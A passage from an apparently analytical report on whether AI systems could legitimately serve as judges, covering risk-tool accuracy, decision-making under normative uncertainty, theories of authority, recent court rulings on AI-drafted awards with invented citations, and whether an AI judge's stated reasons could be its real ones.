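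Someone who objects to outcomes depending on which judge hears the case may welcome the clustering. Whether it is an improvement depends on why people's answers vary. A single consistent answer is better if they vary because people are careless, but if people disagree about how much privacy a tenant should have, the model settles that disagreement the same way for every tenant in the country. A slight bias towards landlords would then affect every case, whereas a biased judge affects only the cases they hear.

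Accuracy could also be measured against what judges actually decide. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail cases in which 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, decided whether to release a defendant on a personal bond or require cash bail. For each magistrate, the researchers built small decision trees (flow charts of up to five questions about factors such as the defendant's age, earlier warrants and pending cases). A tree's answer counted as correct if it matched that magistrate's decision. The trees matched between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's decisions.

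The result is less striking than it sounds because the researchers first set aside the cases that none of the good trees got right, which made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's total. Magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a program that always refused would match most of their decisions. When the researchers checked a sample of the excluded cases, every one involved a recording error, charges in another county, or a detail the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked, all of which a program working from the database alone would have missed.

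Accuracy cannot be defined as agreement with judges until someone says which judges are right, because judges often decide similar cases differently. Similar cases ended the same way 76% of the time before the same magistrate, but only about 55% of the time before different magistrates. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or under, so a machine could copy one of them perfectly and still be wrong about most young defendants by the other's standard.

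Risk tools avoid this problem because they estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, miss a court date or receive a new conviction, and later events can prove those predictions wrong. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these tools. Researchers usually score them by AUC, the chance that a tool assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend than to one who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In one review of six pretrial tools, the scores ran from 0.64 to 0.73. Comparisons with human judges have given mixed results, and where courts have introduced the tools, they have changed judges' decisions modestly at most.

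AUC is popular partly because simple accuracy can mislead. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will is right more than 95% of the time but useless. Even an excellent forecast does not settle the decision. Suppose a tool correctly estimates that a defendant has a 35% chance of being arrested again. Whether to lock him up depends on how much risk the public should bear to keep people out of jail, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi accept that the choice of threshold is normative. They add that it is much harder to measure whether a legal opinion is correct.

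The same difficulty affects a study of bail in New York that Posner and Saran discuss. Researchers estimated that decisions based on their program could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee, and the program did better partly because many judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge. Those judges were making mistakes under the statute, but a realist might think they may have been correcting a statute that left out something important. More data on who fled would not settle which view is right.

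### Cases without an answer key

Some writers argue that in the hardest cases there is nothing for a machine to be accurate about. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper in which Eric Alston, of the University of Wyoming's law school, and William Lehr, of MIT, identify three kinds of case where the information available at the time of judgment runs out. The first is novelty, where social or technical change produces facts that the law was not designed for. For example, an automated assistant might have sent the landlord's text messages without his ever reading them, and there might be no earlier ruling on whether its promises bind him.

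The second kind is imprecision, where the facts and the legal standard are both known but do not settle whether the case meets the standard. If the tenant had to act reasonably, and she waited two days in January before calling a plumber, a court could decide either way. The third is incommensurability, where a judge must weigh interests that have no common measure, such as a newspaper's freedom to publish and a family's privacy.

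Alston and Lehr argue that an algorithm can weigh evidence only against values someone has already set, and that in a hard case the court's task is to set those values. They think this limit will remain however capable AI becomes. They would therefore use AI in routine cases, and more widely to restrain bias and noise, but leave the decisive judgment in hard cases to humans.

They are surely right that nobody can check these decisions against an answer key when the decision itself has to settle the answer. But this is equally true of human judges, who, like an AI, come to a new case with values they formed earlier. If a judge can revise her values when she sees what they imply for the tenant, the argument needs a reason why no machine could ever do the same. Experiments on present systems can't easily support a claim about every future one. They also argue that when an AI decides hard cases,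 political choices move from the courtroom to the people who design and govern the system. This point doesn't depend on the claim about future systems, and it would hold even if the designers chose well.

### Sixty per cent for one legal theory

Cox raises a related problem but does not claim that hard cases lack right answers. Her concern is normative uncertainty, or not knowing what one ought to do even when all the facts are known. A self-driving car may calculate exactly how many people are in its path and how badly it would injure each of them, while its owner still does not know whether it should swerve. Judges face this uncertainty when they are unsure which theory of judging is correct. Cox calls such a theory a "jurisprudence", meaning a complete account of what a judge ought to do, including law, morality and whatever else matters.

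A judge with normative uncertainty does not know what to want. This is different from disagreement, since a judge sitting alone can be uncertain. It also differs from the difficulty of making a machine do what its designers intend. In a children's programme that Cox describes, the children tell a robot father to arrange things so that they never have to clean their playroom again, and he puts the children in the bin. They knew what they wanted but expressed it badly.

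The better-decision argument assumes that we know which decisions are better or, if we don't, that we can pick the most plausible theory and build a machine to follow it. Cox argues that picking this way is irrational, partly because it ignores the stakes.

Suppose that a tenant's lease allows deductions from the rent only if the landlord agrees in a signed document. The landlord agreed by text message, and the tenant, relying on this, spent the rent money on the boiler. Nobody disputes these facts. On the first theory, courts should hold people to what they signed, so she must be evicted. On the second, courts should not let a landlord go back on a promise after a tenant has relied on it, so she may stay. The judge has a credence of 60% in the first theory, meaning that she thinks it is 60% likely to be correct, and 40% in the second. If the first is correct, letting the tenant stay is a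 minor wrong, since the landlord loses a few hundred pounds. If the second is correct, evicting her is a grave wrong. We can score the severity of these wrongs as 10 and 100.

| Decision | Wrong if the first theory is correct (60%) | Wrong if the second is correct (40%) | Expected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evict her | 0 | 100 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 |
| Let her stay | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

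A machine built to follow the more plausible theory evicts the tenant, while a judge who takes account of both theories lets her stay, even though the judge thinks the law is probably on the landlord's side. With these stakes, eviction would be the better choice only if the judge were more than about 91% confident in the theory that favors the landlord.

The other error is violating dominance, the principle that one should prefer an option to another if it is at least as good on every theory and better on some theory. If the judge has decided to evict, for example, there is still a choice between ordering it at once and allowing six weeks. Both options are equally good on the first theory, but immediate eviction is wrong on the second, so the judge should allow the six weeks. A machine that follows only the first theory has no reason to prefer the delay and may well order immediate eviction.

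The argument from dominance is more secure than the argument from stakes because it compares options only within each theory. The argument from stakes puts both theories' wrongs on one scale, but neither theory gives a basis for counting a grave wrong under one as ten times a minor wrong under the other. Some theories may only rank decisions, with no measure of how much worse one is than another. Cox acknowledges this problem and says that nobody has a general solution.

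Minimising expected wrong can also give extreme views too much influence. Suppose the judge gives 1% credence to a theory on which evicting the tenant is a wrong of 2,000, and 99% to the theory that favours the landlord. The expected wrong is then 20 for eviction and 9.9 for letting her stay, so the tenant wins because of a theory the judge thinks is almost certainly false. Few people would want courts to work like that, so we cannot simply tell judges, or machines, to minimise expected wrong.

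A formalist might reply that judges should apply the law without making such calculations. But that is itself a theory of what judges ought to do, and a judge may be unsure whether it is correct.

### Whether a machine could weigh the theories itself

Cox develops her argument with an imaginary "Chief Justice Robot" that follows programmed rules, and extends it to systems trained towards a set objective. But a language model need not apply one legal theory to every case. Given the tenant's file, it could describe both theories, estimate how plausible each is and how much is at stake, and then produce the table above. Cox partly accepts this. She discusses research on "uncertain AI", machines designed to be unsure what people want, which therefore act cautiously and ask questions. She thinks such machines might suit adjudication if they work in conversation with humans. So a machine can take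 normative uncertainty into account, even if most so far have not.

A model can describe how different legal philosophies would decide a case without relying on them when it decides the case itself. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a story by Lon Fuller in which trapped cave explorers kill and eat one of their party, and five fictional judges with different philosophies decide whether the survivors are guilty of murder. They asked how each judge would decide the version of the war-crimes appeal in which the precedent favoured upholding the conviction and the defendant was remorseful. The model predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would overturn it and one would not decide. When told to decide the appeal itself, using each philosophy in turn, it upheld the conviction every time. Even when it had to reason as a legal realist, it gave policy reasons for the result that the precedent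 already supported.

GPT-4o is an old model, and later ones may do better. GPT-5's perfect score on the accident case does not show whether they do, because a model that weighed several theories and always found the same one stronger would get the same score. A better experiment would keep the law and the facts of the crash fixed, raise the damages from $750,000 to several million, and test whether the decisions under South Dakota's standard change.

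Even if a model did weigh theories, its estimates of their plausibility would come from its training, so in that respect a choice made in advance would still govern every case. A human judge's education and temperament also shape how she weighs theories, but they affect only her own cases. Cox calls this issue the "scope of choice", meaning how much one decides at once, and compares it to the difference between following a diet and ordering each meal from the menu. A court system with hundreds of judges tries out many weightings of the theories, and lawyers can compare the results before the law settles. If one model decides everything, there is only one weighting. Designers could use several models with different weightings, but then whether the tenant kept her home might depend on which model was assigned to her case, the kind of lottery that machines were supposed to end. So the consistency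 that makes AI judges attractive conflicts with keeping an open mind about what the law requires.

All this makes it harder to suppose, as the equal-accuracy test requires, that an AI decides "at least as accurately" as a human. The idea is clear enough when there is a fact to find or a plain rule to apply. For other cases, we can use the idea of dominance and suppose that the AI's decisions are at least as good as the human's on every legal theory we take seriously. We then don't have to choose between the theories or put them on a common scale. Volokh's panel of experts could try to test whether an AI meets this standard, if the panel included members of every school of legal thought and the AI had to satisfy each school separately.

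No current system is known to meet that standard. Even GPT-5's perfect score under Wyoming's clear rule includes errors on any theory that lets judges avoid an unjust cap. Supposing that a system does meet the standard is still useful, because if people would object even to that AI judge, their complaint could not be that it gets the law wrong, whatever they believe the law to be.

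## Who has the authority to judge

Even if a machine decided well, people could still complain that nobody gave it the right to decide. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that most writing on automated decisions overlooks this complaint because it treats accuracy, fairness or efficiency as if they entitled a system to decide. Suppose you invest well and care about a friend who spends on impulse. You would manage her savings better than she does, but you have no right to manage them. Accuracy concerns how someone uses power, and Stone and Mittelstadt hold that how power is used cannot settle who may use it.

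The example makes the point a little too easily, because your friend is entitled to manage her own finances, even badly, whereas a tenant and her landlord cannot each decide their own dispute. Someone else has to decide it, so competence becomes a much better reason for preferring one candidate to another. But it is still only a reason to appoint the better candidate, and it does not give authority to someone nobody has appointed, such as the passer-by in the gallery.

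Stone and Mittelstadt examine three theories of what gives a decision-maker the right to decide: consent, public reason and democratic authorisation. They consider automated systems of every kind, including those that screen job applicants, so their conclusions need some adjustment for courts.

### Consent

On the consent theory, a state that makes people obey laws they dislike infringes their freedom unless they chose to give it that power. Consent must be informed and voluntary, and Stone and Mittelstadt find that consent to automated systems is often neither. People may not know that a system is deciding about them. Companies keep the workings secret, and most people would understand little of even a full account of a model with millions of interacting features. Many also have no real alternative. A defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use a risk tool, and a school that still handles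 admissions by hand may be too far away. Poorer people have the fewest alternatives, so under a consent standard they would be the most likely to face illegitimate systems. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best justify low-risk uses.

If a court's legitimacy required consent, human judges would not be legitimate either, so the lack of consent is no reason to prefer them to AI. The tenant with the broken boiler did not consent to a human judge. Her landlord sued her, and the judge could have ordered her out even if she had not come to court. Someone accused of a crime has even less choice.

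Arbitration is different because the parties choose it. The American Arbitration Association announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) that its AI arbitrator opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, both sides must agree to use it, and either can insist on an ordinary arbitration instead. Quinn Emanuel, an American law firm, reports that the association advertises cost savings starting at 35–45%. The firm also reports that the system had issued no award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree.

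Because a human arbitrator still issues the award, the parties have not consented to a machine's decision in the full sense, and it isn't clear that American law would let them. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes a specialist named Schmitz, who doubts that an award would be enforceable under the Federal Arbitration Act without a human's sign-off. Milo is more relaxed about the principle and thinks that parties who know what they are agreeing to can give AI a larger part in resolving their dispute.

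Two building firms with lawyers can give that kind of consent. A tenant probably could not if the agreement to AI arbitration were on page nine of a lease form that every landlord in the city used. Consent could therefore give some AI arbitrators a right to decide, but not an AI judge in a court that people have no choice about attending.

### Public reason

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that reasonable people will always disagree about morality and religion, however carefully they think. He concluded that a state may use power only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. The state must be able to defend those essentials with public reasons, which draw on common sense, uncontroversial science and shared political values rather than one group's religion or philosophy.

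Stone and Mittelstadt object that public reasons settle too few questions to make most automated systems legitimate. For example, someone has to choose the threshold at which a risk tool's forecast justifies detention. Reasonable people will choose different thresholds, partly because they disagree about what prison does to jobs, families and mental health. Rawls expected public reasons to settle fundamental matters, such as basic rights and the roles of the main institutions, but not details like this one. Stone and Mittelstadt allow for exceptions where a system has become part of the basic structure of society, or where the people it affects share many beliefs.

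Courts are surely part of that basic structure, and Rawls regarded a supreme court as the model of an institution that gives public reasons. So even if the theory cannot determine the threshold in a risk tool, it should apply to the decision to let a machine judge cases. Fewer wrongful evictions and shorter queues are reasons that any citizen could accept. The belief that only a being with a soul may judge is not such a reason, because it depends on a religious doctrine. The objection that nobody can hold a machine responsible would be acceptable as a public reason, whether or not it is correct. The theory therefore limits the arguments each side may use but does not settle which side is right.

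### Democratic authorisation

Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation. They argue that any community has to limit its members' freedom, and that power becomes objectionable when some people decide for others on unequal terms. Democracy removes the inequality by giving every citizen equal influence over how the community governs itself. They accept that it may sometimes produce worse decisions.

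Stone and Mittelstadt think that legislatures and regulators could authorise automated systems by setting limits within which experts make the technical choices. Citizens would not have to vote on every case or understand the technology. A parliament already does this with insurance companies when it authorises them to sell policies and forbids them to discriminate, but does not set anyone's premium. The legitimacy that real democracies confer is a matter of degree, because rich people have more influence than poor people.

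This theory fits courts better than the others do. In most countries, voters do not choose their judges. A judge's authority comes from a constitution, a statute and an appointment, and voters influence each of these only indirectly. A machine could in principle receive its authority in the same way.

But a machine's maker may also need authority. The American company Northpointe developed COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, and many courts used it in decisions about detention before trial. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that this gave Northpointe some of the state's power over defendants, and that such a new relation needs its own authorisation. The same would apply to an AI judge. If a statute allowed "the court's system" to decide rent disputes, and a private company retrained the system every few months, the company would be choosing a new judge each time without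 authorisation.

### When the appointed person hands over the decision

Courts have so far faced a different form of the authority problem, in which a person with the power to decide seems to have delegated the decision to a machine. In April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award on this ground in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. A care home had claimed about $1.2 million from a public health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because notice of the dispute came almost three years after the authority had refused to pay, and the contract allowed only 90 days. To support his own reasoning, he cited one article and four decisions that did not exist.

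The case comes close to a real equal-accuracy test, because Sheehan had no power to correct the arbitrator's errors of law. Under Quebec's rules, an award stands even if it is "surprising, or even legally tenuous". Sheehan had also rejected the care home's argument that the result was contrary to public policy, noting that the province's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice clause. He still set the award aside, because the parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to a decision made by the person they chose.

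Accuracy still mattered to the ruling. Sheehan thought the arbitrator might have changed his mind if he had looked the cases up, and that a breach too trivial to affect an award would not justify annulling it. He also said that an award need not be annulled merely because an arbitrator used AI to draft it. It is hard to tell from the judgment whether he would have annulled this award if the AI's work had been flawless.

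Invented citations also don't prove that a machine made the decision. The arbitrator may have decided for himself that the notice was too late, asked a chatbot for supporting cases and failed to check them. That would be careless, but the decision would still be his. Sheehan answered that people often discover their first view is wrong only when they try to write down the reasons for it, so an arbitrator who leaves the writing to someone else has skipped part of the deciding. This is a good argument against delegating the drafting, but it applies equally to delegating it to a human assistant.

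The rule against delegation applies in full to human assistants. Sheehan quotes the Canadian Judicial Council's guidance that no judge may delegate decisions to an assistant or a computer program, "regardless of their capabilities". In the South African case about Milo's draft, the Supreme Court of Appeal held that an assistant may never usurp the arbitrator's function. A judge who secretly let a more learned colleague decide the tenant's case would break the same rule. So the rule protects the choice of decision-maker, and would protect it equally if the parties or the state had chosen a machine.

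### A robot on the South African bench

In *FJL v TGO*, decided by the High Court of South Africa in July 2026, one judge went further. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from their private school to a public one. An acting judge ruled that they should stay, and later that this order should take effect while the father tried to appeal. The acting judge's second judgment contained about a dozen faulty references. Some gave the wrong citation for a real case, some joined quotations from different cases, and one cited a case that did not exist.

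The three judges who heard the father's appeal against the later ruling all dismissed it. Two declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately that AI was the most plausible source of the non-existent case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She added that if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the father had not received the hearing before a court that section 34 of the constitution guarantees. Because she did not reach that conclusion, her remark does not bind other courts, as the law firm Webber Wentzel notes in *The right to a human judge*. The firm still expects it to be influential.

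Opperman looked for reported cases in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States in which a judge had openly delegated a decision to AI, and found none. She gave four reasons why the guidance in those countries suggests that it would be unacceptable:

- The law gives judicial power to human judges.
- Judges have a duty to decide cases that they may not delegate.
- Litigants are entitled to human adjudication.
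- Outsourcing the reasoning would undermine judges' accountability.

Only the last of these would help someone deciding whether to change the law. The first describes the present law, which a legislature could alter. The duty not to delegate binds whoever holds the office, but doesn't determine who may hold it. The claim that litigants are entitled to a human is what a defender of AI judges disputes. Accountability supplies a reason, but it would bar a machine only if no machine could be accountable.

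Opperman found the references unreliable, reconsidered the father's case under the real law and reached the same result as the acting judge. Neither side had argued that the faulty references made the acting judge's order void. Earlier the same month, the Supreme Court of India had taken a much harsher view in a ruling that Opperman quotes. It held that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if they had no bearing on the outcome. This treats authority as separate from accuracy, but it seems excessive. When a judge misreads a real precedent on a side issue, nobody thinks that the parties may ignore the order. Relying on an invented precedent on a side issue is a worse lapse, but it is no stronger evidence that someone else decided the case.

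### Power that the public can check

False citations exposed both the arbitrator in Quebec and the acting judge in Johannesburg. A judge who relied entirely on a more accurate machine would leave no such clue, so it will become harder to tell who decided a case as machines improve. Webber Wentzel doubts that litigants could enforce a right to a human judge under these conditions. South African courts presume that judges keep their oath unless there is strong evidence against it, and the most likely sources of that evidence, a judge's drafts and deliberations, are confidential.

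In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that power nobody can check in this way is defective even when the people who hold it behave perfectly. He uses "authority" to mean the right to exercise power, which is roughly what this report has so far called legitimacy, and "legitimacy" to mean following the proper procedures and limits. On his account, people gain authority when those subject to their power authorise them to hold it, usually through democratic processes. Officials then have power over citizens only because the citizens granted it, which restores the citizens' standing as the officials' equals.

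Lazar adds a publicity requirement. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether those in power hold it by right and use it properly. He asks us to imagine a state that pursues good ends but whose citizens cannot discover whether it respects the limits on its power. They could not hold officials to those limits, because they would never know of a breach. Lazar thinks they would also not be the officials' equals, because social equality depends partly on how people understand their relations with one another. He concludes that people have equal treatment only if they can tell that they have it.

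This seems too strong as a claim about a single encounter. A judge can be completely fair to a tenant who wonders whether he secretly despises her. It is more convincing as a claim about a permanent arrangement. If tenants as a group could never find out whether the rent court followed the law, they would depend on the goodwill of the people running it, even in years when those people behaved well.

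Lazar requires the people who hold power to explain their decisions to the whole community, not only to the person who lost the case. An explanation that satisfies the tenant is therefore not enough if journalists, lawyers and voters cannot use it to check the court. On this view, parties to arbitration may be able to waive an explanation for themselves, but a litigant in a public court cannot waive one on everybody else's behalf.

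Human judges meet the requirement only in part. Nobody can inspect a judge's thoughts, but the public can attend the hearing, read the judgment, follow the appeal and find out who appointed the judge. An AI judge could work under the same arrangements, but the public would also need to know which version of the model decided the case, what instructions it had, and who could change either. Lazar points out that the head of Northpointe could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions simply by telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. Because COMPAS is secret, the public could not easily have detected such a change. His argument is therefore strong against a court that rents a secret model from a company, but much weaker against a court that publishes its model and lets outsiders test it. Even then, a reasonably competent citizen could not understand a decision by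 reading the model's billions of numbers, so the court would have to show in some other way that the system had followed the rules.

Disclosure rules for human judges are looser than Lazar would want. Webber Wentzel reports that judges in England and Wales generally need not describe their preparatory work, including any use of AI, and that New Zealand's guidance explicitly allows judges to use a chatbot without disclosing it. The Council of Europe's December 2025 guidelines give parties a right to know which elements of a decision AI assisted with. According to press reports, a draft South African policy would require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI and name the tool.

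### An AI judge created by statute

A legislature could avoid the problem of delegation by giving the power to the machine directly, but in some countries an ordinary statute would not be enough. Section 174 of the South African constitution allows the appointment of any suitably qualified "woman or man" who is a fit and proper person, and new judges must swear an oath. Webber Wentzel concludes that a judicial office belongs to a person under oath, and that section 34 therefore contains a right to a human judge. That is a natural reading, although the drafters presumably chose "woman or man" to include women, not to exclude machines.

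The text may also leave room for an AI tribunal. Section 34 provides for a hearing before a court "or, where appropriate, another independent and impartial tribunal or forum", while section 174 concerns judicial officers. A parliament that set up an AI tribunal for small rent disputes might argue that the rule about women and men did not apply to it. Opperman would presumably disagree, since she holds that judicial authority must remain "human, accountable and transparent". Either way, a constitution can settle whether an AI judge is lawful today without giving any reason against amending it.

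Suppose, then, that a parliament amends the constitution to allow AI judges after an election in which they were a main issue. The state owns the model, publishes its instructions and lets losing parties appeal. The tenant can no longer object that nobody authorized the AI to evict her. She may have voted against the party that authorized it, but a human judge could also have been appointed by a government she voted against.

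She could still raise a concern about independence. A government that wants to control human judges has to bribe, threaten or replace them one at a time, and some will resist or resign in public. If every rent case goes to the same model, whoever can change its instructions can change every judgment at once. Opperman records that South Africa's judges resolved at their 2026 conference to keep ownership and control of any AI systems the courts use, and they seem to have had a similar concern. That would protect the model from ministers, but it would also give a few senior judges more influence over ordinary cases than they have ever had.

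It might also become impossible to withdraw authority from AI judges. Lazar counts the power to replace those who disappoint us among the conditions for using power properly. A parliament could repeal the statute that authorised AI judges, but if the courts had trained no new human judges for twenty years, nobody could take over. Voters would still have the right to change their minds, but they could not use it. Keeping enough human judges working would largely solve this, though it would reduce the savings that made AI judges attractive.

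Both concerns are serious, but they are about how to design the institution. If a parliament dealt with them, an AI judge would have roughly as good a claim to authority as a human one. But no vote can settle whether the tenant has a right that limits what a majority may authorise. Estlund's argument about random trials implies that a parliament could not make eviction by coin toss legitimate just by passing a law. A coin toss is illegitimate because its result does not depend on the truth, and an accurate machine does not have that defect. An objector would need to find some other defect in the machine that a vote could not fix.

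### Principle or precaution in the law

Existing rules may show whether lawmakers believe there is such a defect. A rule is a precaution if the reasons for it would no longer apply once machines became reliable, and a principle if they still would.

Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". This reads like a principle, because it sets no condition about how well the AI performs. But a recital explains a law and is not binding by itself. The binding part of the Act classes as high-risk the systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law, and it imposes duties such as human oversight. The recital justifies that classification by the risks of bias, error and opacity, all of which better technology might reduce.

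Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, is more clearly a precaution. The right that Huq examined does not apply when a contract requires the decision, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. Consent and democratic authorisation, two of the theories that Stone and Mittelstadt examine, can therefore make an automated decision lawful under the article. If the right expressed a principle that only humans may judge humans, it would be odd to let a national parliament set it aside by ordinary legislation.

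The Indian ruling on invented precedents is also a precaution, since it requires lawyers and judges to verify what they cite, and the court said the ruling did not affect the rightful use of AI. The Canadian guidance is a principle, because a judge could not delegate to the program however much it improved, but a judge may not delegate to a human assistant either. Of these texts, only Recital 61 requires a human whatever the machine can do, and it gives no reason why a system free of bias, error and opacity would still need one.

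## Whether a judge's stated reasons must be the real ones

Plato's comparison of two doctors suggests why an accurate and unbiased system might still not be enough. The doctor who treats free people can explain his prescriptions because he understands how illness works. The doctor who treats slaves relies on trial and error and on copying the first doctor's prescriptions. Tasioulas compares this second doctor to a machine-learning system trained on a vast store of data. Plato used the comparison to argue that laws should begin with preambles explaining their purpose, so that they persuade citizens as well as command them. Tasioulas extends it to judges, who he thinks should explain their decisions to the people bound by them.

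His argument starts from the fact that people plan around the law. A tenant who spends her rent money on a boiler because her landlord promised to deduct the cost is relying on courts to apply the rules about promises. If she loses, the judge's reasons can show her which rules the court applied and how it answered her arguments, and they give her something to challenge on appeal. They can also assure her that the judge was guided by the law and did not reach a lawful decision by luck, but only if they are the judge's operative reasons, the considerations that actually produced the decision.

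### Four conditions

Tasioulas raises four worries about AI judges, which amount to four conditions that an explanation has to meet:

1. It must exist. Even the engineers who built a system may be unable to say why it reached a particular decision.
2. The person judged must have access to it. A company may keep it secret, or it may be too technical for anyone but a specialist.
3. It must be the kind of explanation that could justify the decision.
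4. The justification must have helped to cause the decision.

An explanation can be complete and easy to follow without justifying the decision. Tasioulas's example is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Snow explains the classifier's answers, most of which may have been right, but it is not a reason to call an animal a wolf. Lex Machina, a program, predicts the results of American patent cases, apparently better than patent lawyers, using data such as the names of the judges and law firms. If it decided cases, a truthful explanation to a losing party might be that clients of his law firm usually lose before this judge. He would understand the explanation, but it wouldn't show why he ought to lose.

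A system can also produce an excellent justification that played no part in its decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe INACIA, a Brazilian system in which a language model classifies a case as grounded in law or not and then explains the classification. If the model had in effect settled the classification before it began the explanation, the explanation could be legally sound without having influenced the result. Tasioulas calls this sort of justification "fool's gold". He is replying to Volokh, who "carefully tried to avoid saying" that an AI judge should explain why it reached its result. Volokh asks only for reasons that support the result, the only kind his panel of experts could grade.

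When a system produces only a score or a verdict, engineers can try to explain that output from outside the system. One method, LIME, changes the input slightly, records how the output changes and picks out the features that mattered most. Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that such an explanation may not hold for other cases, and that several contradictory explanations may be equally plausible for the same system.

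Language models have changed the debate since Tasioulas first presented his argument in 2021. A current model can give the tenant reasons in plain English that cite the right statute, address her arguments, and would justify the decision if they were the real ones. The model's inner workings are still unreadable, but so are a judge's. The condition most in dispute is now that the stated reasons must have caused the decision.

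### The Martian and the syntax monster

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that AI judges will never meet that condition, even if their judgments match a good human judge's word for word. The argument uses two imaginary creatures. A Martian knows the position of every particle in the universe and works out what ink marks a human judge would have left on the page. A syntax monster does the same from statistical patterns in earlier texts. Each orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, as a human judge would have. If Tom asks why, the true answer would be about particles or patterns of letters. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that Tom could then leave "with a chuckle and impunity", because that answer explains how the order was produced without justifying it.

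This fault matters in a judge because we expect a legal decision to rest on reasons, whereas an economist's forecasts rest on correlations anyway. The standard is deliberately low. Even a human judge who mechanically applies a bad rule meets it, since "there is a rule" is at least an attempt at justification. According to Ebrahimi Afrouzi, an AI judge cannot meet even this standard, because it only predicts which outcome people would regard as right. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) summarises a similar argument that a court's power to bind the parties depends on case-specific reasons, and that statistical systems cannot supply these, however accurate they are.

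Ebrahimi Afrouzi also replies to Volokh that in many cases nobody knows the right result in advance, so the result's authority depends partly on the process that produced it. A process that decides by correlations and adds reasons afterwards lacks the defence available to one that decides by reasons. If courts tried to fix this by checking that the added reasons justified each outcome, a human judge would have to decide every case afresh, making the machine redundant.

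The thought experiment is less damaging than it looks, because the Martian's decisions do depend on the law. If parliament had abolished the rule that made Tom liable, a human judge would have decided differently, and the Martian would have predicted that. The rule therefore affects what happens to Tom, although the Martian never treats it as a reason. A clerk who reads out a judge's order may not treat the rule as a reason either, but Tom can accept the order from the clerk because the judge weighed the reasons. The real objection seems to be that nobody in the Martian's court has weighed them, and it applies only to a machine that does no weighing of its own.

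Ebrahimi Afrouzi assumes that every relevant machine is like that. But developers now also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer whether or not a person would have given it. Describing a model's workings as correlations doesn't show that it cannot follow a rule, just as describing a judge's brain as electrical activity doesn't show that she cannot. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that an algorithm reduces to the activity of its circuits, while human reasoning does not reduce to the activity of neurons. That claim is much of what a defender of AI judges would dispute. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also allows that machines might understand what they write, reason about morality and even be conscious. It is hard to see why a machine that can do all that could not decide a case because of a rule. Experiments could help show whether current models ever do so.

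### Judge Mann's coin

Cox answers arguments like these by looking at human judges. She calls an explanation "aligned" if the reasons that justify the decision are also the ones that produced it, and she argues that conscientious judges often cannot give an aligned explanation. Her judge faces normative uncertainty, but his operative reasons are good and he knows what they are, so her argument doesn't rely on prejudice or hidden motives.

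In her example, a driverless car with nobody inside is heading for a crossroads where a van full of law students has broken down. Turner, a security researcher, hacks the car and makes it swerve, which saves the students but injures a cyclist called Primo, who sues. Judge Hugh Mann considers two theories of what he ought to do, and thinks each is 50% likely to be correct. Under one, the emergency is no defence because Turner used Primo's body as a mere means of saving others, while under the other it is a complete defence. A wrong decision would be equally serious under either theory. Since nothing favours either option, he can rationally toss a coin.

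| Ruling | If the first theory is correct | If the second theory is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Primo wins | Right | Obviously wrong |
| Turner wins | Obviously wrong | Right |
| Turner wins, and the opinion mentions the coin | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

The coin favours Turner. Judge Mann should not say so in his opinion, because on both theories the case is not a toss-up. An opinion that mentioned the coin would therefore be wrong on both, while one that relies only on the emergency has an even chance of being right. So he writes that the emergency is a complete defence, and his stated reasons leave out the coin toss that decided it.

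Few cases are so evenly balanced, but Cox thinks the problem is general. For example, a judge might be 60% confident that the law favours the landlord but let the tenant stay because a wrongful eviction would be the much graver mistake. She will presumably write in her opinion that landlords must keep promises on which tenants have relied, without adding that she thinks this is probably not the law. That is more troubling than the coin, because she is stating as law something she believes is probably false.

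Even so, neither judge's stated reasons are worthless. Without the emergency, Judge Mann would have had no theory on which Turner could win and would not have tossed the coin. If the landlord had promised nothing, the other judge would have ordered the eviction. The stated reasons made each ruling possible, but unstated ones determined the final choice, so the explanations are incomplete. The stated reasons also matter after the ruling, since Primo can attack them on appeal and later courts may have to follow them.

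Cox adds that explanations fall short even in easy cases, where every theory leads to the same answer, because readers can't tell from the opinion which theory the judge would follow in a harder case. This is a reasonable worry for someone choosing judges, but it matters less to a tenant who has lost an easy case and wants to know why. The judge can answer her with a reason that all the theories share.

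### What language models leave out

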